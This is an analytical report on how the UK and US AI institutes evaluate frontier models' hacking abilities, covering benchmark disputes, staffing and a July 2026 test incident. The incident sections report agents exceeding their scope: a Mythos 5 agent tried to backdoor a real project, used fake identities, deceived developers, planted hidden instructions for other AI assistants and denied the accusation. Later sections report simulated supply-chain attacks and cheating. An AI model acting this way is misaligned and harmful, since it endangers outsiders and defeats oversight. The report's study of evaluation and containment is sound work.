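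Mythos Preview reached the final stage on 18 of the 41 flaws, according to Bollwerk's *ExploitBench*. GPT-5.5 did so on two, according to Bugcrowd. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap (p < 0.001). The flaws are public, so a model might have learned about some of them in training, but it probably didn't just copy existing exploits. Seunghyun Lee, an experienced browser researcher and one of the benchmark's creators, read the model's transcripts one by one. He said Mythos Preview had reproduced a vulnerability that human researchers had failed to crack for over a year, The Decoder reported.

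The benchmark's creators included Mythos Preview in it under a collaboration agreement with Anthropic, and Bugcrowd sells security testing, so neither is disinterested. But automatic grading leaves less room for favouritism than a written verdict.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored about the same on AISI's expert CTFs, but Mythos Preview completed nine times as many exploits on ExploitBench. AISI's tests evidently didn't capture whatever separated the two models on V8, so similar CTF scores didn't mean similar ability to exploit real software, at least in this case.

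However, the size of the lead depends on which vulnerabilities the test includes. On *ExploitGym*, a larger benchmark with 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120, a lead of about 30% rather than ninefold. The choice of vulnerabilities also mattered in Anthropic's own test on a version of Firefox without some of its defences. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72% of attempts, nearly always using the same two bugs, but in only 4.4% after Anthropic removed them.

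Epoch AI found that some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were talking about an earlier version of Mythos Preview, while others relied on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

### The critics' objections to Anthropic

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made the most specific objection. In remarks the institute republished, she pointed out that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates. She also argued that withholding the model prevented independent experts from checking the claims and helped Anthropic look responsible.

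Her first two points are sound. Finding a thousand real flaws in 1,100 reports would be an impressive result, but if it took 100,000 reports to find them, the volume would overwhelm the maintainers. The later tests give only partial evidence of what share of reports are real. At curl, one of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities was real, but five is too few to estimate a rate. Semgrep's August figure of 80% covers only one type of flaw.

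In a partial reply, Semgrep's founder said that a model that can write a working exploit can check its own findings, because a successful attack shows that the flaw is real. This check can rule out false alarms only for flaws that Mythos Preview exploited, not for those it only reported. The reply also doesn't include the comparison with older tools that Khlaaf asked for.

Davi Ottenheimer, another security specialist, objected that outsiders couldn't verify Anthropic's claims, and he cited AISLE's experiment. The headline figure of thousands of severe zero-days is hard to check. Anthropic extrapolated it from fewer than 200 hand-reviewed reports, according to a Tom's Hardware analysis that Quinn describes. A random sample of 200 would be large enough to estimate the share of valid reports to within about seven percentage points, but outsiders would need to know how Anthropic chose the reports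 and who judged them.

Anthropic published cryptographic commitments for some undisclosed flaws. These are coded fingerprints of a document that let readers check later that nobody has altered it. They can prove that Anthropic had written a particular description by a certain date, but not that the flaw is real or serious. Readers can't check that until maintainers publish a fix.

Bruce Schneier, a prominent security technologist, reportedly dismissed Mythos as marketing hype in a video and gave AISLE's research as his main evidence. He was questioning how special this one model was, not whether AI can hack. Months earlier, Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) had argued that AI agents were improving at every phase of an attack and would change everything. AISLE's first experiment is too weak to support his dismissal of Mythos, because the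 models were given the relevant code and often couldn't tell when it had been fixed.

According to an unconfirmed report based on a LinkedIn profile, Schneier is an adviser to AISLE. Fort's post quotes Schneier's praise of the company's results but doesn't mention that role. If the report is true, readers should have been told, just as they should know about XBOW's early access or Mozilla's collaboration. Until someone confirms it, the weakness of the evidence Schneier cited is a better reason for doubt than his motives.

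Anthropic profits when people believe its model is uniquely powerful, but an announcement can be marketing and still be true. Khlaaf works for an institute that campaigns against the power of AI companies, and AISLE and Semgrep have products to sell. These interests are reasons to check the numbers, and most of the numbers above can be at least partly checked.

### The objection to AISI

Khlaaf, Stenberg and Schneier were all criticising Anthropic's announcement, and Schneier later praised AISI. None of their criticisms shows that AISI measured anything wrongly. AISI can be criticised, though, because people used its evaluation to check a claim it hadn't tested. It could have reduced the confusion with one sentence in April saying that it had not examined Anthropic's zero-days.

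Khlaaf's two points also apply to AISI, though less strongly. AISI's April CTF chart compares Mythos Preview with other AI models, not with conventional security tools. A CTF also can't measure the burden that false alarms place on a maintainer, because it scores a model only on whether it finds the flag, with little penalty for wrong guesses.

The Kimi K3 test added real vulnerabilities to the institutes' published results, but it did not test whether models could discover them. To test that, AISI could give Mythos Preview and an older model the same unfamiliar code, tools and budget, and ask the maintainers to judge every report without knowing which model wrote it. The main obstacle would be the maintainers' time, since Stenberg's team was already receiving more than one security report a day in May, and he said he might soon have to cut his hours.

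## Who does the testing: staff, leaders and contractors

Designing a fair test of that kind takes people who understand both AI models and the daily work of security. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, but it doesn't say how many of them have attacked or defended real systems for a living. Its two current directors come from politics, business and the civil service. An outside firm designed and built the simulated networks behind its best-known results. CAISI has a much smaller budget and less stable leadership, with at least three people in charge during 2026.

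### How many people the institutes employ

The often-repeated figure of "over 30 technical staff" at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is more than two years old. AISI first reported a team of that size in May 2024 and still displays the figure on its website, above posts from 2026. The table gives figures with their dates.

| Date | Staff | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 23 new researchers since October 2023 | AISI |
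| May 2024 | More than 30 technical staff | AISI |
| May 2026 | Roughly 100 employees in total | New York Times |
| June 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | AISI |

The last two figures conflict. The total for May comes from a New York Times article that The Star republished as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has policy, operations and strategy teams, so if it has more than 100 technical staff, its total must be well above 100. The newspaper may have mistaken the technical figure for the total, or AISI may count people on secondment or part-time contracts. AISI's own figure is safer to use because it is better placed to know.

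Neither figure shows how many people work on hacking. AISI lists seven examples of its research areas, from cyber misuse to the influence of AI on people's opinions. If it divided 100 people equally among them, each would have about 14, but the actual cyber team could be half or twice that size.

CAISI's staff are harder to count because there seems to be no public headcount or pay scale. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press article from 30 November, puts CAISI's funding at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's. The article also gives it a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. At $250,000 a year per employee, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The actual number could be higher, because CAISI may also borrow staff from the rest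 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### Pay and the cost of expertise

The Star reports that AISI staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there. Some call the job a government "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay for a whole career.

AISI could probably afford to pay its best people more if the rules allowed it. Paying 100 technical staff the maximum salary would cost £14.5 million, about 22% of the £66 million it receives each year, before employer's taxes and pensions. The budget also has to cover contractors and grants. In October 2026 the government promised the institute a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money could fund new posts, but it won't raise the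 salary ceiling unless ministers also change the rules.

The pay ceiling should be a smaller obstacle to hiring security practitioners than to hiring AI researchers. Bowley used British rates of $125–190 an hour for a human expert. At those rates, a penetration tester (someone companies hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses) who billed 1,500 hours a year would bring in about £140,000–213,000. The tester's salary would be lower, because the employer's costs and profit also come out of that. So AISI's top rate should compete with what many experienced testers earn, though probably not with what the few who can write browser exploits could earn elsewhere. If AISI has too few practitioners, pay is unlikely to be the whole reason.

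### Promotion, recruitment and security clearance

Peter Wallich, formerly AISI's senior AI risk manager, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion structures can also frustrate staff. He added that even well-meant hiring practices, such as hiding candidates' names from recruiters, can make it harder to spot people with rare skills. He didn't say how many candidates AISI had lost this way.

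Hiding candidates' names from recruiters may do particular harm in security, where people build reputations by finding flaws. Maintainers often credit the finder by name when they fix a vulnerability, and a recruiter who knows the candidate's name can check those credits in a few minutes. Without that check, a standard panel interview may favour someone who talks well about hacking over someone with a long public record of doing it.

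To get around some of this, AISI has piloted "Class Approvals", a quicker hiring route that keeps the usual interview and oversight standards. It also announced a San Francisco office in May 2024, partly to recruit there.

Security clearance is a harder problem to solve. Wallich said the process is long and restrictive, and can stop experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. AISI recruits internationally, so this affects the people it most wants to hire. The Star reports that Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who came to AISI after Harvard. It isn't public whether he has clearance.

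The clearance rules probably limit what colleagues working on cyber tests can tell each other. Intelligence staff may know how a hostile state breaks into networks but be unable to tell the uncleared engineer building the cyber range. The engineer may then build a network with outdated weaknesses, and the intelligence staff may be unable to explain publicly what is wrong with it. AISI hasn't said how it deals with this, or how many of its cyber staff have clearance.

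### Who runs AISI

AISI has changed its director twice since the summer of 2025. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer of the intelligence and cyber agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025. He replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, who had moved up to a senior post in the technology department, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont's official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, includes running an AI research laboratory and crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents. His career has been in national security, but the biography doesn't establish that he has broken into networks himself.

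In August 2026 AISI announced that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete would become director (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). De Zoete was Rishi Sunak's AI adviser when Sunak was prime minister, and he led the work to set up AISI (Oxford Martin School, *Henry de Zoete*). Before that he was a political adviser, digital director of the Vote Leave campaign and founder of a company that helped people save on household bills. He says he has invested in over a hundred start-ups (Trendall, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, 2026). None of this is operational security experience. Readers would need a register of his interests to know whether any of those start-ups sell AI or security products.

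Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, shows that he had been at AISI from the start, although UKTN described him as joining it. He was head of safety in the taskforce that became AISI and later led its technical research and evaluation teams. He therefore provides continuity, but he is a career civil servant, not a security specialist. AISI named both men as its directors when it published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 30 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

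The departure of the chief technology officer probably matters more to the tests. Jade Leung, who had held the post since 2024, stepped back for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became AISI's vice-chair. She had already spent a year dividing her time between AISI and her role as the prime minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says the prime minister will get a new adviser but names no new chief technology officer for AISI. The institute still has senior scientists, but Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who were its chief scientist and research director in June, are known for research on AI or cognition, not security.

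A director decides what to test, what to publish and when to tell a minister that a result is too weak to use. That takes judgement and some independence, but not the ability to write an exploit. Someone senior still has to notice when a cyber range is unrealistic or a capture-the-flag score is misleading, and the public biographies don't show who does that for AISI's cyber work.

Parliament could ask, but it has had trouble getting a meeting. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, dated 7 September 2026, Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a July request and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. Much of the delay came before de Zoete's appointment, and the committee wanted to discuss AI and jobs, not AISI's staff. Still, AISI has a special reason to answer MPs promptly, because it asks the public to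 trust its confidential methods.

### Changes at the top of CAISI

The American institute's leadership has been less stable. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, a Biden appointee, resigned in 2025, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. In 2026 Collin Burns became director and left within a week. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns left after the White House realised he used to work for Anthropic.

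Chris Fall took over as CAISI director in April and resigned in July. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, worked at the Office of Naval Research and spent three years as a vice-president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The administration gave no reason for his resignation, though an official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

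CAISI's acting director is Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST. NIST (2026) announced his confirmation as its director on 6 July, only two weeks before Fall's departure became public. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department hadn't said when it would appoint a permanent CAISI director. Burns had worked at an AI company, and Fall and Raman have long records in science and engineering, but none of the published accounts describes a career in computer security.

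It isn't clear how many staff, if any, CAISI lost below that level in 2025 and 2026. It kept publishing, and its assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI came out in the month Fall resigned, so the change of director didn't stop the testers from working. A longer vacancy could do more harm, because an acting director with a large agency to run has little time to defend an awkward finding against the White House or a developer.

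CAISI also seems to have lost some standing in Washington. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, and didn't name CAISI as a participant, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The omission would be odd if the administration saw CAISI as its main source of expertise on AI and hacking. But it isn't conclusive, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which is participating.

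### Expertise from outside the payroll

Contractors did some of the most specialised work behind AISI's tests, so counting only its employees understates the security experience involved. The clearest case is SpecterOps, a security company whose staff attack clients' networks to find weaknesses. AISI has publicly thanked it for "designing and building" the ranges used in its research on multi-step attacks. SpecterOps says that the people who design its ranges carry out the same attacks for clients, and that every scenario uses routes that have worked in those attacks.

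If so, the attack routes in AISI's ranges draw on more expertise than you would expect from its staff list. But the description comes from a sales page, and the network around an authentic route may still be unrealistic.

One problem with this arrangement is that SpecterOps sells ranges, including dozens of ready-made scenarios, to AI developers as well as governments. A developer that practised on similar networks could raise its models' scores on AISI's ranges, even if the models improved less at attacking unfamiliar ones. There is no evidence that this has happened, or that SpecterOps has sold anyone AISI's own ranges. AISI could reduce the worry by asking the company how much its scenarios have in common and publishing the answer.

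AISI also needs enough expertise of its own to check what it buys. A contractor has little reason to point out that its range is too easy, and a customer without practitioners on its staff might not notice. SpecterOps also offers to compare models with human completion rates, so it may already have the kind of human results missing from AISI's reports on The Last Ones. If so, AISI should try to get permission to publish them.

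AISI also gets outside help from Irregular, which worked on its harder CTFs, and from a bounty programme it launched in November 2024 for new tests and better tools for running agents. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 and again in September 2025 to exchange staff between their institutes, but neither government has said how many people have moved.

AISI's most authoritative source of help is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises the country on computer security. When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said the institute would build on the NCSC's expertise and work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* reproduces the announcement. This could mean anything from the NCSC reviewing every cyber range to it receiving a copy of the results. The public record doesn't show what the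 NCSC did on the Mythos Preview evaluation, so the relationship isn't evidence that the NCSC endorsed that result.

The NCSC follows the subject closely. In August 2026, after models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during evaluations, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight. The NCSC warned that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough". Whitehouse didn't name AISI, but the advice applies to anyone who runs such tests.

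### The objection to staff from AI laboratories

Sceptics could object that AISI's machine learning experts don't know how real attacks and defences work. They could also object that its people from AI companies share those companies' outlook and will design tests that suit it.

Few named critics make either argument against AISI. Khlaaf, Stenberg and Schneier were criticising Anthropic, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute objected to AISI's powers, methods and military partnership, not its staff. The New York Times wrote that many people fear AISI's work is insufficient, citing AISI's lack of regulatory power, limited information and secrecy. The doubts about staff are still worth examining because readers who know where AISI recruits may well have them.

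AISI's account of its recruitment gives some support to the first doubt. AISI says its technical staff come from industry, academic and non-profit laboratories, and mentions the national security community only when describing its policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times reported that some employees came from intelligence agencies, but didn't say what they do now. "Industry" could also include security companies.

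The tests themselves are better evidence of whether AISI has practitioners. If it lacked them, its tests would probably omit things that practitioners care about, and the April evaluation did leave out active defenders and false alarms. But AISI itself pointed out the lack of defenders, and more than a year earlier Ghanem had described what a realistic range needs, so somebody at AISI evidently understood the problem. A shortage of time, money or people to build the range explains the omission at least as well as ignorance does.

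This work also requires machine-learning expertise. A veteran penetration tester without it might set the token budget too low and wrongly conclude that a model couldn't finish a cyber range. Someone who knows how these systems fail has to work out why a model stalled, whether it cheated and whether a better prompt would have helped.

The doubt about outlook has a factual basis in the careers of AISI's leaders. Irving had worked at Google Brain and OpenAI and was at Google DeepMind when AISI recruited him, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024). Leung co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and then led OpenAI's governance team, according to BusinessCloud. Ian Hogarth, the chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining, giving up potentially large gains, so he no longer has that financial reason to favour the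 company.

Previous employment is a poor guide to what someone will conclude, even though ties to former colleagues and shared assumptions are harder to give up than shares. Khlaaf, whose objections to Anthropic's claims were the most specific, used to work at OpenAI. AISI's staff have reported that every leading model they tested had major safety gaps and that models from OpenAI and Anthropic try to cheat, which doesn't look like deference to former employers.

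A shared outlook among staff would more likely affect which questions they study. People who joined an institute because they fear very powerful AI may be readier to test whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack alone than whether its false reports waste software maintainers' time. That choice can also suit developers, since a finding that a model is dangerously capable partly advertises it. AISI's published work fits this explanation, but it fits AISI's official remit to study serious risks equally well. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require knowing which proposed tests AISI rejected and why.

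The White House took the firmest action against someone with a laboratory background when it removed Burns. That only weakly supports the objection, because Anthropic and the administration were in a dispute at the time. A concern about independence would apply equally to people from other AI companies, and a rule against hiring from any AI company would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models.

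AISI staff who hope to work for a developer may also hesitate to embarrass it. The former staff whose moves are easiest to trace went elsewhere. Wallich joined the Constellation Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, and RAND's *Antony Declercq* shows that AISI's former head of institutional strategy is now at RAND Europe. Two people can't establish a pattern, and neither was a hacking specialist. AISI could publish how many technical staff leave each year and how many of them go to companies whose models it tests.

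MPs have worried most about a conflict of interest involving someone outside AISI. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what assessment the government had made before allowing it. The same question would be reasonable whenever a senior tester leaves AISI for a developer.

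### What a qualification can prove

Penetration testing is a useful comparison because its customers also have to trust specialists whose work they can't easily check. In Britain, companies usually test sensitive government systems under CHECK, an NCSC scheme that expects qualified and security-cleared people to lead the work. CREST, an industry body, accredits companies and examines individual testers, partly through practical exercises. Customers can ask who will do the test and what qualifications they hold.

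The customer also gets a detailed report, which normally lists the systems the testers were allowed to attack, the test dates, the findings and the steps to reproduce each weakness. If a finding looks wrong, the customer's engineers can repeat those steps. Readers of AISI's evaluations can't repeat its tests, because they don't have the range or, in the case of Mythos Preview, the model. But penetration test reports are normally confidential, so AISI tells the public far more about its results than most accredited testers do.

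A certificate proves only that someone could do certain tasks on the day of the exam. The exams don't cover most of what goes wrong in an AI evaluation, such as too few attempts, a low token budget or a model that looks up the answer. A fully certified team could still conclude that one model is better than another when their scores differ only by chance. Past work for a famous employer is even weaker evidence of expertise, because it shows little about which skills the person used there.

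Qualifications matter most for questions that statistics can't answer. A practitioner can judge whether a real firm would leave the weaknesses in The Last Ones in place, which steps would set off an alarm and whether 20 hours is a sensible estimate of the time a human would need. If AISI's staff have that experience, it could say so without naming anyone or giving attackers useful information. For each evaluation, it could state how many of the people involved had worked as attackers or defenders and for how long, which contractor built the test and who outside AISI reviewed it.

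AISI could also ask people who didn't build the ranges to inspect them. Hiring ten accredited testers for two days each would cost $20,000–30,000 at the rates Bowley used, a tiny fraction of AISI's budget. The testers would need to record their judgements separately before discussing them, and AISI would need to publish the disagreements as well as the average.

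## The July 2026 testing incident and what it shows about the institute

AISI's competence is hard to judge from biographies and headcounts, but an incident in July 2026 provides more direct evidence. During a routine cyber test, AI agents used the open internet to target people unconnected to AISI. AISI had taken a risk it should have reconsidered, but it responded quickly once its monitoring raised an alarm, and it published a detailed account. The incident is a good reason to doubt how well AISI contained its agents that summer, but only a weak reason to doubt the scores it had already published.

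### What the agents did

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to selected partners, as it does the earlier Mythos Preview.

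Most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent. After its first attempts on the range failed, it searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and wrongly concluded that a real developer's software offered a way in. It proposed a change to that software that contained hidden malicious code, then used fake identities to press for approval. It also sent deceptive messages to two developers and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent publicly posted its account details so that other agents in the test could use them, iTnews reported.

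The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warned against using the counts of 17 actions and 2 to compare the two models, because AISI hasn't shown that it tested them under matching conditions. AISI reports that Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent (p is about 0.02), but they weren't, because some agents reused what others had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the figures are only weak evidence that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behaviour.

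### How AISI found out and what it disclosed

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

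That hour began with the alert, which came up to three days after the first unsanctioned action. The main attack alone lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News.

An outsider spotted the malicious code before AISI stepped in. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned the software's maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent denied the accusation and used a second account to back itself up. Demir, who didn't know he was arguing with an AI, began to doubt his conclusion, but then confirmed it by running the code in an isolated environment. The maintainer rejected the change.

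Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly". That fairly describes how AISI ended the test, but Demir and the maintainer, not AISI, kept the malicious code out of the software.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but the agents did affect people. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where a suspicious user tried out its code. The agent also took up volunteers' time, and GitHub, the site that hosts the software, confirmed violations of its terms of service. AISI acknowledged that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant rather than because a technical barrier had stopped the agent.

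AISI publicly disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after the alert, in a post and a technical report that Pinsent Masons says is 35 pages long. It had already told GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind. AISI admitted that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. It did not name the other five models. It planned an independent review by METR, but none of the titles in AISI's list of posts up to 26 October announce the result.

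### Why the agent carried on

In August, AISI couldn't say whether the Mythos 5 agent understood that its targets were real. The agent's written reasoning was inconsistent. At one point it concluded that GitHub was probably the real site, but it still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

AISI then replayed the situation, giving Mythos 5 a summary of the agent's progress and repeatedly editing the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When researchers asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model often agreed that it would, then went ahead.

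Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the original transcript. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of its replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. These rates are a better comparison than the raw count of actions, because every model faced a similar situation. But the 83% doesn't show how often a fresh test would end in an attack, because each replay began partway through a run that had already gone wrong.

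These results weaken the most reassuring explanation, that the agent attacked real people only because nobody had told it they were real. It may still not have believed what it was told.

### The repairs

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) announced that the institute could resume most testing. Several AISI teams had worked on the repairs with support from the NCSC, and AISI described the result as a first phase.

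It had promised three changes and said it had now made all of them:

- Staff must actively justify giving agents internet access, and the ranges have finer controls on what agents can reach.
- Monitoring follows each test live and can flag or block an action outside its scope.
- Test designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and they check that each task has a solution within the rules.

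AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the first change mainly removed an exception. The first two changes resemble conditions that Anthropic announced on 31 August for outside organisations testing its models with reduced safeguards. Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* reports that these conditions include no internet access by default and monitoring throughout the test. AISI may therefore have needed similar controls anyway to keep testing Anthropic's models.

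A test AISI published in December gives some idea of how well the repairs are working. It used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ranges but no security team responding to alerts. SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The agents had no internet access during the test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI can evidently still measure large differences in capability without connecting agents to the internet.

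But AISI had made another set-up error. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines meant to block them. The result therefore shows what the models can do once they have a foothold, but is much weaker evidence of whether they could have gained one. Because the new controls had cut off internet access, the error could distort the result but didn't put people outside the test at risk.

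They also make it harder to compare new scores with old ones. If an agent could look things up in one test but not in the next, a lower score might reflect the missing internet connection rather than a weaker model. AISI could measure this effect by running one older model on the same range with and without a tightly filtered connection.

### What a simulated internet can measure

Testing whether a model will attack outsiders without permission is harder with the internet off, because the model needs outsiders to attack. In September, AISI got around this with Petri, which uses language models to simulate the whole environment, including the websites and people the agent meets. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), every action in the test was simulated, so nothing could reach a real system. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers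 to see what the model would attempt without them.

In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-5.5 never completed one. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Those percentages would match 3 and 14 attacks in 48 runs each. If those are the actual counts, chance would rarely produce so large a gap (p is about 0.006).

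The simulations are more informative than the July count because AISI designed them to measure this behaviour and could vary the instructions. When it told GPT-6 Astra that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Better instructions might have helped in July too, but AISI couldn't have relied on them to protect outsiders.

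GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of the attacks might not have happened if the reply had been a clear no. The 29.2% is therefore partly a result of how AISI designed the conversation.

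AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have recognised the simulation and changed its behaviour. It said only that the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. AISI also based the scenarios on earlier incidents, which helps it check whether a known failure recurs but not whether a model will fail in a new way.

### Failure or competence

The July incident can be read as a security failure by a body that judges other people's security. Willison, a software developer who writes widely read commentary on AI, was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing. He found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had also switched off the classifiers. AISI had isolated the agents from its own systems, and none of them tried to break out. But Willison is right where the public is concerned, because it had no comparable protection from the agents.

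AISI also had warnings. Its study of cheating, published on 21 July, included the model that had tried to get into AISI's test systems when faced with an impossible task. iTnews reports that OpenAI disclosed a similar incident the same day, and Dey reports that Anthropic and Meta also had incidents that summer. Four days after the study was published, AISI's agents were working on a hard task with access to the open internet. In some runs, their instructions wrongly made the task look impossible to solve within the rules.

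The other reading is that prompt detection and full disclosure are signs of competence. Schneier, who had reportedly dismissed Mythos as hype, took roughly this view. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, he called AISI "a good group" and approved of the lessons it had drawn. He compared the agents to a genie that grants a wish in an unexpected way, saying they had gone beyond their assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition.

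Schneier doubted that better prompts could prevent this in general, because the models don't understand context well enough. He was much harsher about the companies, and said he held them to a higher standard than he did independent evaluators. But he also said everyone doing this work needs to understand that the models are "relentlessly proactive". He praised AISI's lessons and its testing work, but not the open internet connection.

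I think Willison is right about how AISI prepared the test, and Schneier about how it responded. AISI's prompts named the three networks to attack but didn't tell the agents what was off limits. Human penetration testers normally agree on those limits in writing before they start. AISI responded well, but it was also lucky. The alert came from general security monitoring, after the agent happened to use Tor. AISI describes no other live alert, and it found the other unsanctioned actions by reviewing the runs afterward. An agent that had avoided Tor might have carried on for longer.

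AISI deserves more credit for disclosing the incident than for detecting it. The malicious change was on a public website, so part of the incident could have become public anyway, but few people could have traced it to AISI. AISI could have published only a short notice, but it described its own mistakes and released some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done for their tests.

Some commentators suspected the incident was a publicity stunt to show off the developers' models, according to Pinsent Masons. Schneier rejected the idea of a conspiracy. Staging the incident would also have been odd for AISI, because it had to admit poor judgement and pause some of its most important work.

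### What it says about earlier scores

The open connection put outsiders at risk but didn't necessarily change any score, though it's reasonable to ask whether an institute that made these mistakes can measure accurately. Keeping an agent away from outsiders is a different task from scoring it correctly. The most serious attempts also failed, so they couldn't have helped the agent finish the range.

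The incident is also weak evidence of whether an evaluator is good, because open internet access and disabled classifiers had been common practice, according to AISI. If a reader was 80% confident that AISI's measurements were sound, and thought such an incident was 1.5 times as likely at an institute with unsound measurements, their confidence should fall only to about 73%. These numbers are illustrative, but the drop would be large only if the incident were much more likely at an institute with unsound measurements.

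Agents in the July incident found and used what earlier agents had left online, so separate runs weren't always independent. This matters more for accuracy than the open connection does. If it had also happened in April, Mythos Preview's ten attempts at The Last Ones would have provided less evidence than ten independent attempts, and the true margin of error would be even wider. There is no evidence that it did, and AISI's scan of about 40,000 older transcripts is a better way to find out than guessing from the July runs.

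The misconfigured instructions are one of three known set-up errors in 2026, along with the impossible task in the cheating study and the router error in December. The errors don't all push scores in the same direction, because an impossible task makes a model look weaker than it is, while the router error made the test easier. AISI disclosed all three itself. Nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many tests it ran.

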